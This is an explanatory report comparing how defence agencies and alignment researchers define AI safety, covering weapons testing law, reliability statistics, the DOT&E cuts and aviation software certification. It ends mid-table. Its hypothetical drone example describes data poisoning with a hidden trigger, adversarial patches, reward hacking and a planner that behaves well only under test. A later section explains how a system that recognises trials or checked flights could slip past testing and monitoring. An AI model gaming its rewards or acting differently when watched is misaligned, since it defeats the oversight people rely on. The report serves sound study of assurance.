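# How national security missions shape what governments mean by AI safety

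## What defence agencies and alignment researchers each mean by AI safety

AI safety is the field of research and policy that deals with harm from artificial intelligence. Two groups in it judge systems by different standards, and a system can meet either standard while failing the other. Defence ministries, intelligence agencies and their contractors came to AI safety from testing weapons, aircraft and software. They ask whether a system does its assigned job under realistic conditions while an enemy interferes. Alignment researchers, who work mostly at AI companies, universities and non-profit institutes, ask whether a system pursues the goals people meant it to pursue.

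Several government bodies recur in this report. The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, runs the American armed forces and buys their equipment. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) brings AI into the department and writes guidance on how to test it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the military. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies and has funded work on finding hidden triggers in AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own secret networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests commercial models with their developers. In Britain, the Ministry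 of Defence runs the armed forces, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science ministry, tests advanced models and funds research. AISI and the NIST centre both had "Safety" in their names until 2025.

### A drone that can fail in five ways

Suppose an army flies a reconnaissance drone over a border region to look for missile launchers. The drone depends on two AI components. A target recogniser, a neural network trained on thousands of labelled photographs, identifies the objects in the camera image. A planning agent controls where the drone flies, what it looks at again and what it reports to headquarters. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries many courses of action and a scoring rule rewards the better ones.

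Both components are ordinary. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) lists object recognition for surveillance and reinforcement learning for autonomous systems among the uses its rules cover. The ministry has since described that directive as its principal policy framework for AI.

The drone's possible failures:

- Fog. The training photographs showed clear weather. In fog the recogniser labels a fuel lorry as a launcher.
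- Painted patch. Enemy engineers paint a pattern on the roofs of their launchers. A person looking at the image still sees a launcher, but the recogniser reports a bus.
- Planted trigger. Someone slipped altered photographs into the training data. The recogniser works normally until a yellow square appears beside a vehicle, and then it reports empty ground.
- Inflated reports. The scoring rule gave the planner a point for every detection it reported. The planner learned to report doubtful shapes as launchers and to count the same lorry twice.
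- Good behaviour only under test. In trials the planner flies and reports as its designers intended. In service, where the cues that mark a trial are missing, it follows a different policy.

The reports inflate because the scoring rule rewards false detections as much as true ones. With T true detections and F false ones, the planner scores T + F. Headquarters has to send someone to check each false alarm, so it values the flight at something closer to T − cF, where c is the number of true detections needed to offset one false alarm. Each extra false report raises the planner's score by one and lowers the value of the flight by c. As long as false reports are easier to produce than true ones, further training will raise the planner's score while making its flights less useful to headquarters.

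### The working vocabulary

The agencies' central term is assurance, meaning the arguments and evidence that give justified confidence that a system will meet stated requirements in its intended use. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) uses the phrase "justified confidence" and describes the office's job as showing that AI systems meet requirements and support the mission through ethical action. Jane Pinelis, then head of AI assurance at CDAO, put it more bluntly in a talk included in GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support* (2022): whatever the department gives its troops has to be "an asset and not a liability".

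Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a primer from the British military's research laboratory, describes assurance as weaker than a guarantee. It advises testers to try to make the system misbehave, and says that if they find no evidence against the system, they probably have not looked hard enough.

An assurance case sets out the evidence as a structured argument. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of them CDAO staff, put the same claim at the top of every case. The claim is that, from design to disposal, the system will do what it is meant to do and create no "unacceptable risks", as long as it stays within the limits set for its use. For the drone, the supporting claims would cover how accurate the recogniser is in bad weather, how secure the training photographs are, and how well the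 planner's scoring rule fits the mission.

Verification checks that the builders met the specification, and validation checks that the specification was the right one. Suppose the written requirement is to report at least forty launchers a week. A planner that reaches forty by reporting lorries as launchers passes verification but fails validation, because headquarters wanted reports of real launchers. Machine learning makes both checks harder. As Dstl explains, training data partly replaces written requirements. Developers train the recogniser on photographs instead of writing down what a launcher looks like from above in every light, so the verifiers have little to compare it with except more photographs.

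Robustness is the ability to keep working in bad conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines it as the ability to avoid "unacceptably poor performance regardless of inputs or mission context". This definition emphasises the worst case, which an average score can hide. For example, if two in every hundred test photographs show fog, a recogniser that fails on every foggy one and gets the rest right still scores 98 per cent. The European Defence Agency uses a stricter definition from an international standard, which requires a system to maintain its level of performance in any circumstances, a requirement few real systems could meet.

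Researchers outside defence use the word in much the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes robust systems as ones that continue to behave as intended on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs designed to make them fail. The usual term for robustness to deliberate manipulation is adversarial robustness. The manipulation can target inputs (as with the painted patch), training data (as with the planted trigger) or components.

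A threat model specifies who or what may cause harm, with which abilities and by which route. For the patch, the threat is an enemy who can repaint his own vehicles and has some idea of how the recogniser works. For the trigger, it is someone with access to the training photographs, perhaps a supplier. Fog involves no adversary, and neither does the rule that inflates the reports, which well-meaning engineers wrote. Kapusta and colleagues classify adversarial threats as external causes of risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence, also includes a threat model in which the AI system itself is the adversary. In that case, the adversary is the system being tested, and it may be capable enough to affect what the testers see.

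Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Governments tend to shorten this definition. The UK government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes alignment as making sure that AI acts as intended, without mentioning goals. In practice, many researchers also leave out goals and focus on behaviour, which they can observe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* explains that they do so because scientists still largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have.

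The shorter definition is hard to distinguish from the top-level claim of a CDAO assurance case, since both concern whether a system produces the intended results. But two planners could produce identical flight logs in every trial and behave differently only once they are in service. To say what is wrong with one of them before it does any damage, a researcher needs a claim about what produces its behaviour. One such claim is that the planner has misaligned goals, meaning that it has acquired objectives that differ from the intended ones. A system with misaligned goals can do harm by pursuing them competently.

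### Which failures each definition covers

The table applies each side's usual definition of safety to the drone. Defence agencies define it as assured performance, meaning that a system is safe enough when it has shown it can do its assigned job under realistic conditions. Alignment researchers define it as the absence of misaligned goals.

| Failure | Defence agencies: assured performance | Alignment researchers: misaligned goals |
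| --- | --- | --- |
| Fog | Yes, as poor reliability | Usually no; a mistake |
| Painted patch | Yes, as an adversarial attack | Usually no; a robustness problem |
| Planted trigger | Yes, as data poisoning | Partly; the behaviour is hidden, but an outsider put it there |
| Inflated reports | Yes, if testers look for it | Yes, a standard case |
| Good behaviour only under test | In principle; trials alone would miss it | Yes, a central worry |

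The terms in the left-hand column need care because the Pentagon uses "safe" for only one of the properties it wants in AI systems. The Department of Defense also wants them to be secure, effective, governable, accountable, traceable and reliable, and different offices check different properties. Assurance, which covers all of these, is the nearest match for what public debate calls AI safety. Some academics define safety differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reserves the word for unintended harm in settings without an adversary, which would make the patch and the trigger security problems.

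The agencies' idea of harm is also broader in one respect than a civilian might expect. Kapusta and colleagues took the Pentagon's system-safety standard, replaced its list of harms with a general term, and defined that term to include undesirable effects on "mission outcomes". Under this definition, a drone that fails to detect a launcher has caused harm even if nobody gets hurt.

Defence agencies and alignment researchers both worry about reward hacking, in which a system maximises its reward without doing the intended task. The Department of Defense tells its testers to detect and diagnose it, beginning early in development. It gives the example of an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy forms. The two groups differ in how they describe the damage. In the Pentagon's glossary, a reward-hacking system earns high scores in training and then proves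 ineffective in operations, so the damage is a loss of military usefulness. An alignment researcher would also worry that the system has become good at something nobody wanted.

Even on the alignment side, the case is less clear than the table suggests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* limits misalignment to harm that a system causes knowingly and against the developer's intent, and acknowledges in a footnote that this covers only a subset of what the literature has called misalignment. Whether the inflating planner qualifies would depend on whether anything inside it registers the lorry as a lorry.

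The planner that behaves well only under test is the hardest entry to fill in. The agencies' definition of safety covers it, because the top-level claim of an assurance case would be false for such a drone. But since the planner behaves well in trials, each trial adds misleading evidence that it is sound. US policy also requires that forces be able to notice unintended behaviour and deactivate the system, and the Ministry of Defence requires checks on performance during use. Those measures might catch the planner, but only after the drone has entered service, and only if someone on the ground can compare the planner's reports with the facts.

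Safety engineers object to the right-hand column. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment is a system requirement, a statement of what stakeholders want, and that calling it safety lets developers treat a system as safe because it meets their intent. In system safety engineering, harm to others counts even when it results from what stakeholders intended. If the drone correctly finds a launcher in a crowded street and a strike follows, any harm to bystanders counts even though every component worked.

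The same objection applies to assured performance, which also measures a system against its assigned job. The agencies can answer it at least in part, because their definition of assurance excludes unacceptable risks and US reviews of autonomous weapons must consider the danger to people and things that are not targets. The bare definition of alignment contains no such exclusion or requirement.

### Why the agencies count what they count

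One explanation for the agencies' pattern is that an agency's mission and enemies determine which failures it counts. This is mission framing, or judging a technology's risks by whether they stop an agency from doing its assigned task. An army has opponents who would paint patches to fool its AI systems and bribe its suppliers, and fog or false reports would make its mission fail. When a planner changes its behaviour after deployment, no enemy is responsible, and there is no failed mission to point to until the change causes one. If this explanation is right, agencies should be slow to count that failure, and should count it first where a mission depends on avoiding it.

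AISI does not fit this view easily. It is a security body by name, but in *Our priority research areas* it calls for research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they may attempt, and on how to design systems that do not attempt them. AISI cites small-scale experiments as early signs that advanced AI could actively undermine its intended objectives. Perhaps AISI's mission differs from an army's. If so, the view would still hold, but its proponents would have to explain why a government gave such a mission to one body and not to the other.

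There are rival explanations, and more than one could be true.

- Engineering tradition. The agencies may have inherited their idea of safety from the engineers who test aircraft and software, and would hold it without any enemies. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the general view that AI safety belongs to safety engineering "The Engineering Conception", and finds that it excludes some projects that a broader conception would admit. The inheritance is not perfectly tidy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that defence has historically kept safety cases and security cases apart, so that the phrase "national security safety case", now in use among alignment researchers, would surprise a safety engineer.
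- Procurement. A buyer needs requirements that a contractor can meet and a tester can check, and a system's goals are difficult to write into a contract.
- Influence from AI companies. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) blames the laboratories, which on its account brought an altered meaning of safety into defence and put broad evaluations of capability in place of established military assessments.
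- Timing. The agencies may have formed their concepts around recognisers, before planners became capable enough to worry about. The Department of Defense left generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions of its 2025 guidebook, and gave autonomous systems a separate volume.

Comparing civilian aviation regulators with an air force is one way to separate the first of these from the effect of a military mission. If both count the same failures and overlook the same ones, the military mission cannot fully explain those choices.

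## Assured performance and the testing of weapons

The idea that a system is safe enough once it has done its job under realistic conditions comes from weapons procurement. In the United States it has had a firm legal basis since 1983, when Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in the Pentagon. The director's office (DOT&E) oversees operational tests, which are trials under realistic conditions with typical users and a simulated enemy. Congress wanted someone outside the weapons programmes to find out whether the weapons worked and report to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense.

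### Why Congress wanted an independent tester

A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) protesting recent cuts to the testing office names two weapons whose failures led to the law. One is the M16 rifle, which jammed in Vietnam. A House subcommittee that investigated in 1967 put much of the blame on a change of gunpowder, which meant that soldiers were using a different combination of rifle and ammunition from the one its designers had developed. The other is the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that did badly in trials. It fits the letter's account less neatly, because the operational tests that led Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger to cancel it in 1985 came after the law.

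In June 1983, Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), warned in its testimony *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* that decision-makers were giving test results too little weight. It blamed the urgency of programmes, long lead times and the influence of special interests. The data sheets that the Pentagon sent to Congress left out test results, conclusions and known weaknesses. In 1989, GAO recalled that its 1983 review of trials run jointly by several services had found unrealistic conditions and doubtful analysis. It had thought that some of these problems might come from placing the test programme under the Pentagon's head of research and engineering.

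The Senate approved the new office by 91 votes to 5. Several rules protect its independence:

- Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President must choose a civilian without regard to party, and must explain any removal to both houses of Congress.
- The manufacturer's employees may not take part in the operational test of a major weapon. The U.S. Code makes an exception for people whom the Pentagon also plans to use to run or maintain the weapon in combat.
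- For a major programme, the director decides how many copies of the weapon the Pentagon must buy for testing. A programme manager who could set that number could also decide how little the test would prove.
- A major programme may not go beyond low-rate production until initial operational testing is complete. If the Pentagon puts the weapon into use sooner, the U.S. Code (2019) requires the director to report on it as soon as practicable.

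The director approves test plans and reports the results, but cannot stop a purchase. Others may decide to buy a weapon that performed badly, but Congress will now know of the results.

The law sets two tests, effectiveness and suitability "for use in combat by typical military users". A weapon is effective if such users can accomplish the mission with it. It is suitable if they can keep it in service, which depends on its reliability, maintenance, training needs and safety in handling. The reconnaissance drone from the previous section would be effective if ordinary crews could use it to find launchers that an enemy was hiding, and suitable if those crews could keep it flying through a winter with the spare parts they had. It could pass both tests without anyone knowing why it does what it does.

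Independent testing was not realistic at first. GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988) found that the methods used under the new office were still not sound enough, and that test results tended to make weapons look better than they would prove in combat. People have argued for nearly as long as the office has existed over whether independent testing causes too much delay, and by 1997 the Pentagon was proposing to change the office's practices to save time and money, according to GAO's *Test and Evaluation*.

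### From a requirement to a fielding decision

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, describes how testing traditionally works. Developmental testing comes first and checks whether the system meets its technical specifications and contract requirements. Operational testing then measures whether representative crews can accomplish the mission with it in conditions as close to combat as possible. A system that fails the second stage goes back to the first. The programme office writes a master plan in advance that sets out the thresholds the system must reach and the decision points.

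For the drone, the chain could run like this:

1. Requirement. The army needs to find missile launchers in the border region, in the weather that occurs there, while an enemy tries to hide them.
2. Measure. The programme office turns the need into something testers can count. A flight succeeds if the drone reports every launcher in its area and no lorries, and at least 95 per cent of flights must succeed.
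3. Test design. Testers choose the terrain, hours and weather, recruit ordinary crews, and give a mock enemy paint, nets and decoys.
4. Confidence level. They settle how sure they need to be that the drone really meets the threshold and did not just have a lucky week.
5. Fielding decision. Officials compare the result with the threshold and decide whether units get the drone.

Each step leaves out some information. Under the measure in step 2, a flight that misses one launcher out of six scores the same as a flight that reports nothing, and a drone could pass in step 5 while failing at something nobody quantified. Once a system can perform all its missions and its units can maintain it, the Air Force declares full operational capability, which marks the completion of testing and development.

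### How many clean trials are enough

The simplest way to set the number of trials is to allow no failures. Let R be the reliability that testers want to show, meaning the chance that a single flight succeeds, and let n be the number of flights. If the drone's true reliability were exactly R, it would succeed on all n flights with probability R × R × … × R, or Rⁿ. A worse drone would have a smaller chance still. Testers want a poor drone to have only a small chance of passing, and they set that chance at 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. So they need

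Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

To show 95 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence, the army needs 45 flights without a failure (ln(0.10) / ln(0.95) = 44.9, rounded up). The number rises quickly with higher standards.

| Reliability to be shown | Clean trials at 90% confidence | Clean trials at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
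| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Extra confidence is fairly cheap and extra reliability is expensive. At these levels n is roughly 2.3 / (1 − R) for 90 per cent confidence, so cutting the tolerated failure rate to a tenth takes ten times as many trials. At two flights a day, 2,302 flights would take more than three years. (Civil aviation wants the worst failures of aircraft systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, so the people who certify aircraft software have to rely on other kinds of evidence.)

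The 90 per cent means that a drone with less than 95 per cent reliability would pass this test less than one time in ten. It does not mean that a drone which passes has a 90 per cent chance of being at least 95 per cent reliable. A drone with exactly 95 per cent reliability, which meets the requirement, would also pass only about one time in ten. A manufacturer who wanted a nine-in-ten chance of passing would need to build a drone with about 99.8 per cent reliability. Testers can make the test easier to pass by allowing one failure, but then they need 77 flights to support the same claim.

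### What a new version or a new place does to the result

The formula assumes that every trial uses the same system, that the trials are independent, and that the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. AI makes all three assumptions harder to satisfy.

The first assumption to fail is that the trials are independent. An image recogniser that identifies a launcher correctly in one photograph will normally get the same photograph right every time. Forty-five flights over one valley in one sunny week produce similar images, so they are closer to a few independent trials than to 45.

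The same calculation applies to conditions missing from the trials. Suppose a tenth of the drone's flights in service will meet fog and none of its test flights did. The trials then support 95 per cent reliability only for the other nine-tenths. If the recogniser fails on every foggy flight, overall reliability could be as low as 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent. The army can test in fog too, but showing 95 per cent reliability in each of four kinds of weather takes 4 × 45 = 180 flights without a failure. Those flights would still cover only the kinds of weather the testers thought of. The National Academies consider it certain that AI models in service will meet conditions missing from their training data.

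Updates weaken the evidence from trials in a similar way. Suppose that engineers retrain the recogniser and this changes the outcome of some share d of flights. In the worst case every change turns a success into a failure, and reliability falls from R to R − d. If d is 4 per cent, the old trials now support a claim of 91 per cent reliability instead of 95. Engineers can easily estimate d for a recogniser by running both versions on the same recorded images, though the estimate is only as good as the recordings. Estimating d is harder for the planner, because if the new version turns left where the old one turned right, the flight soon covers ground that the recording doesn't show. When engineers can't put a limit on d, they have to start counting clean flights again from zero. If that happened with an update every month, the army would need 12 × 45 = 540 clean flights a year to keep making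 a claim that originally required 45.

An aircraft changes too, but more slowly, and its engineers can often say which parts a modification affects, whereas retraining a neural network can alter its response to any input. The National Academies also fault the old testing process, which worked well for most Air Force weapons over 70 years. That process clearly separates developmental from operational testing, and they conclude that it will "fail" for AI because it was not designed for AI or software. They want continuous testing, in which aircraft and drones would record what their sensors saw, engineers would retrain the model on cases it got wrong, and testers would check the new version under both the old conditions and the new ones.

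### Autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's AI test guides

The Pentagon applies the weapons-testing approach to autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, but not unarmed systems such as unarmed reconnaissance drones. The weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must normally review each weapon before development and again before fielding.

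The directive's testing rules would be familiar to anyone who has tested a missile. Realistic trials must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request operator input. After a software change, testers rerun earlier tests to check that the critical safety features still work. The directive is mainly meant to prevent unintended engagements, such as attacks on people the operators did not mean to attack.

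It defines a failure as a loss of intended function, and the causes it lists include human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes, enemy hacking, tampering with suppliers, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations. Fog, the painted patch and the planted trigger all fit on that list. A weapon that had learned to pursue the wrong objective could fit too, because the list is explicitly incomplete, but nothing on it would prompt a tester to look for one.

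CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, has divided the work into four kinds of test. Its 2024 guidance defines them in general terms, and they apply to the drone as follows:

- AI model testing evaluates the model and its data by themselves. Testers would run the recogniser on photographs that its developers had not used in training.
- Systems integration testing checks that the model works reliably and securely within the larger system. A recogniser that did well on a laptop might be too slow on the drone's own computer.
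- Human-systems integration testing looks at whether the system helps people understand a situation and make decisions. An analyst who receives sixty alerts an hour may stop reading them.
- Operational testing puts the whole capability through representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries. DARPA's SABER programme, which attacks battlefield AI in order to assess it, belongs here.

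CDAO acknowledges that testing practice is still rough. It warns testers that they will almost certainly divide their data between training and testing wrongly the first time, and that their initial measures will not be the right ones. The second warning is hard to reconcile with a master plan that fixes the thresholds in advance. CDAO also found that many defence testers lacked experience with AI and that tools for testing under operationally realistic conditions were missing. Its software toolkit covers only model testing, and started with programs that classify images or detect objects. The toolkit would therefore help with testing the drone's recogniser well before the planner, the component whose scoring rule went wrong.

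The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook for developmental testers starts from the view that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small changes in input, and their behaviour depends on training data in complicated ways. These problems, along with frequent version changes, limit how far testers can generalise from a particular test, and the calculation above depends on such generalisation. The guidebook recommends mathematical proofs about parts of a system where trials can't cover enough cases. It also recommends involving testers from the beginning of development, while requirements and data are still easy to change.

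Involving testers early makes sense for a model that changes every few weeks, but it also brings them close to the people whose work they judge. The guidebook comes from the Pentagon's research and engineering branch, the same branch that worried the auditors in 1983. This arrangement needs an independent check later, which is DOT&E's job.

Programmes may not follow this advice. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO found in December 2025 that the rules for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not call for involving testers early. GAO made 13 recommendations to the Pentagon and the services. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the senator's letter, it had carried out none of the 13 by August 2026.

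### The cuts to the testing office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E. He justified them in a Department of Defense memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), by citing a review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025).

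Descriptions of the staffing cut range from about half to about three-quarters because they count different things. The office had 94 staff, including soldiers, and the memo left room for 46. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, though Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of the 126 were filled. The budget fell by nearly 80 per cent.

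GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) is the most careful account of the effects. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. The cuts do not explain the whole fall, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes in fields they did not know well, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the Pentagon had stopped work on a non-profit institute's contract to look after the data.

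Two details matter for AI. First, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the reorganisation abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, although new units for cyber and space recovered faster than most of the office. Second, a fast route for buying new equipment, called the middle tier of acquisition, skips many of the usual steps. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 efforts using this route. Staff feared that the armed services could use it to avoid certain requirements for operational testing and live-fire testing, which uses real munitions. An army that wants an AI-equipped drone quickly might well choose this route.

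Hegseth defended this tradeoff in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His argument has merit, since soldiers who wait five years for a well-tested drone are in danger during those years. GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not report a case in which this had happened. However, an understaffed testing office is less likely to discover such cases, so the absence of known failures will be weaker evidence that weapons are reliable than it was before.

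The office has since recovered a little. It had 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026 and released an annual report in March, which Defense Daily's *DOT&E Advises Completion Of Adequate Testing For Large Penetrator Smart Fuze* covers. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to do the job.

Outsiders can now see much less. On 30 July 2026 the director, Amy Henninger, took 25 years of unclassified annual reports off the public website, and readers now need a military identity card to see them. The Straits Times' *Pentagon restricts access to weapons testing reports* (2026) gives the department's explanation that adversaries could use AI to compile scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The worry has some basis, since the reports describe faults in weapons that are in service. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps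 public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes the move as a breach of the office's legal duty to publish.

In late November 2026 the office's future depended partly on a new Congress. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and take over in January 2027. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. Reed called the cuts "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced them. The House defence bill for fiscal 2027, as posted on the legislation site Bill Sponsor, has a section on the office's deputy directors, whose senior rank the reorganisation abolished. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported on 25 November that the two chambers were still negotiating the final text.

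### Whether trials can show what a system is after

Even if DOT&E were fully staffed, alignment researchers would object that a trial is only a sample of behaviour, and that many different objectives can produce the same sample. More trials would not help with the drone's fifth failure, a planner that behaves well only under test. The zero-failure formula puts a lower limit on the planner's reliability in trials, and testers assume that its reliability in service is the same. This planner is 100 per cent reliable in trials, so it will pass 45 flights or 2,302, but its reliability in service could be anything.

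Fog also makes the two numbers differ, but testers can deal with that by flying in fog. Adding conditions doesn't work for this planner, because any condition testers arrange is part of a trial. They would have to hide the signs of a trial, which gets harder if the system is good at spotting them, as some language models already are.

Testers can reply that their work continues after the fielding decision. CDAO says that testing "cannot stop at deployment", and the 2025 guidebook calls for continuous validation of learning systems in the field. This helps because flights in service are samples of R(service) itself, so the formula applies to the right quantity. If the army checks 45 representative service flights against the facts and finds no failures, it has the same evidence for 95 per cent reliability in service that it once had for trials, and it doesn't need a theory of the planner's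 objectives.

The drone's reports are hard to check because someone has to visit the places where it reported launchers and some of the places where it reported nothing. That may be impossible for weeks during a war, and the National Academies warn that forward units often won't have the data links that commercial monitoring systems depend on. Retraining also interferes with the count. Monitoring is supposed to supply the data for improved versions, but each new version makes the previous version's service record weaker evidence of how the system will perform.

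Rare failures are even harder to detect. If the planner departs from its orders on one flight in a thousand, the army would need to check about 2,300 flights to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. A system that could identify which flights the army was going to check could follow its orders on those and depart from them on others, so monitoring would miss the failures just as the trials did.

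How much this matters depends on what the system can do before anyone notices. A reconnaissance drone with a bad objective wastes a patrol's time or misses a launcher, and the army can ground it the next day. The testers' reply is fairly good for equipment like that, because learning about a bad objective from its effects is tolerable. The reply is weaker for a system that controls weapons or can act on many computers at once, because the first failure that monitoring detects may already be too serious to undo.

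## Certification and the rules for safety-critical software

Civil aviation regulators have long had to approve systems whose first failure could kill everyone on board. They do this through certification, a formal finding that a system meets a fixed standard. Trials supply some of the evidence, and much of the rest comes from checking how engineers specified, wrote and reviewed the software, which is the part machine learning disrupts most.

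### From hazard severity to lines of code

An aircraft maker starts by listing how each function could fail and how bad the result would be. Regulators call a failure catastrophic if it could destroy the aircraft, and they require each such failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this figure from accident records. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those, or about 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. If an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, dividing that rate equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

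Severity also determines how strictly engineers must develop the software. The rules are in DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA and its European counterpart published in 2011. It lists objectives, such as checking that the code matches the design, and more of them apply as severity rises. Many military aircraft programmes also use the standard.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Limit for the failure, per flight hour | Objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
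| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | No requirement |

The limits in the third column apply to the failure of a whole aircraft function, including its hardware. DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to the software itself. At level A, someone other than the developer must check 30 of the 71 objectives.

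Suppose programmers write a landing function for the reconnaissance drone in the ordinary way. The system requirement is that the drone must not fall on anyone when its battery runs out. The high-level software requirement is that the drone must land if its battery is low and either it is over its base or the operator has ordered it to land. Low-level requirements specify what voltage counts as low and how often the software reads the voltage, and programmers write code from those. Reviewers must be able to trace every requirement to code and all code back to a requirement.

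Testers write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise, which engineers call structural coverage. The landing rule has three conditions and so eight possible combinations. Level A requires testers to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and four tests are enough:

- Battery low, over base, no order: the drone lands.
- Battery fine, over base, no order: it flies on, so the battery matters.
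- Battery low, away from base, no order: it flies on, so the location matters.
- Battery low, away from base, ordered down: it lands, so the order matters.

Test coverage is measured partly to find behaviour that nobody requested. If some code never runs in any test written from the requirements, then the tests are incomplete, the requirements are incomplete, or the code shouldn't be there. A programmer who hid an extra command in the landing function would have to explain it to a reviewer.

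### Three billion hours without a failure

Certifiers need all this because testing can't show the billion-hour figure directly. The zero-failure formula from weapons testing works here with hours in place of trials. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that λ is no higher than 10⁻⁹, testers need

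e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, which gives T ≥ ln(20) / λ = 2.996 / 10⁻⁹, or about three billion hours.

One aircraft would have to fly for about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years, and nobody could change the software in the meantime.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), worked with a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. The two NASA engineers also checked the obvious shortcuts, including fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, removing the first six bugs reduced the failure rate to about 0.08 per cent of inputs. The trend implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the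 program met the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to get the same hard cases wrong. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, two American computer scientists, tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could establish independence at the reliability aviation needs, since testers would have to wait as long to see shared failures as they would to measure reliability directly.

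DO-178C offers no guidance on models that predict software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the reason, which is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". So certifiers judge the development process as well as the test results. Nobody has shown that meeting 71 objectives produces a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. The argument for the process rests on engineering judgement and a good record, since very few airliner crashes, if any, clearly resulted from code that failed to meet its requirements.

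### The Pentagon's risk matrix and the assurance case

American weapons programmes use a broader standard, MIL-STD-882E, which covers everything from explosives to software. Engineers classify each hazard by its severity and its probability over the life of an item, then look up the risk in a matrix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
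| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
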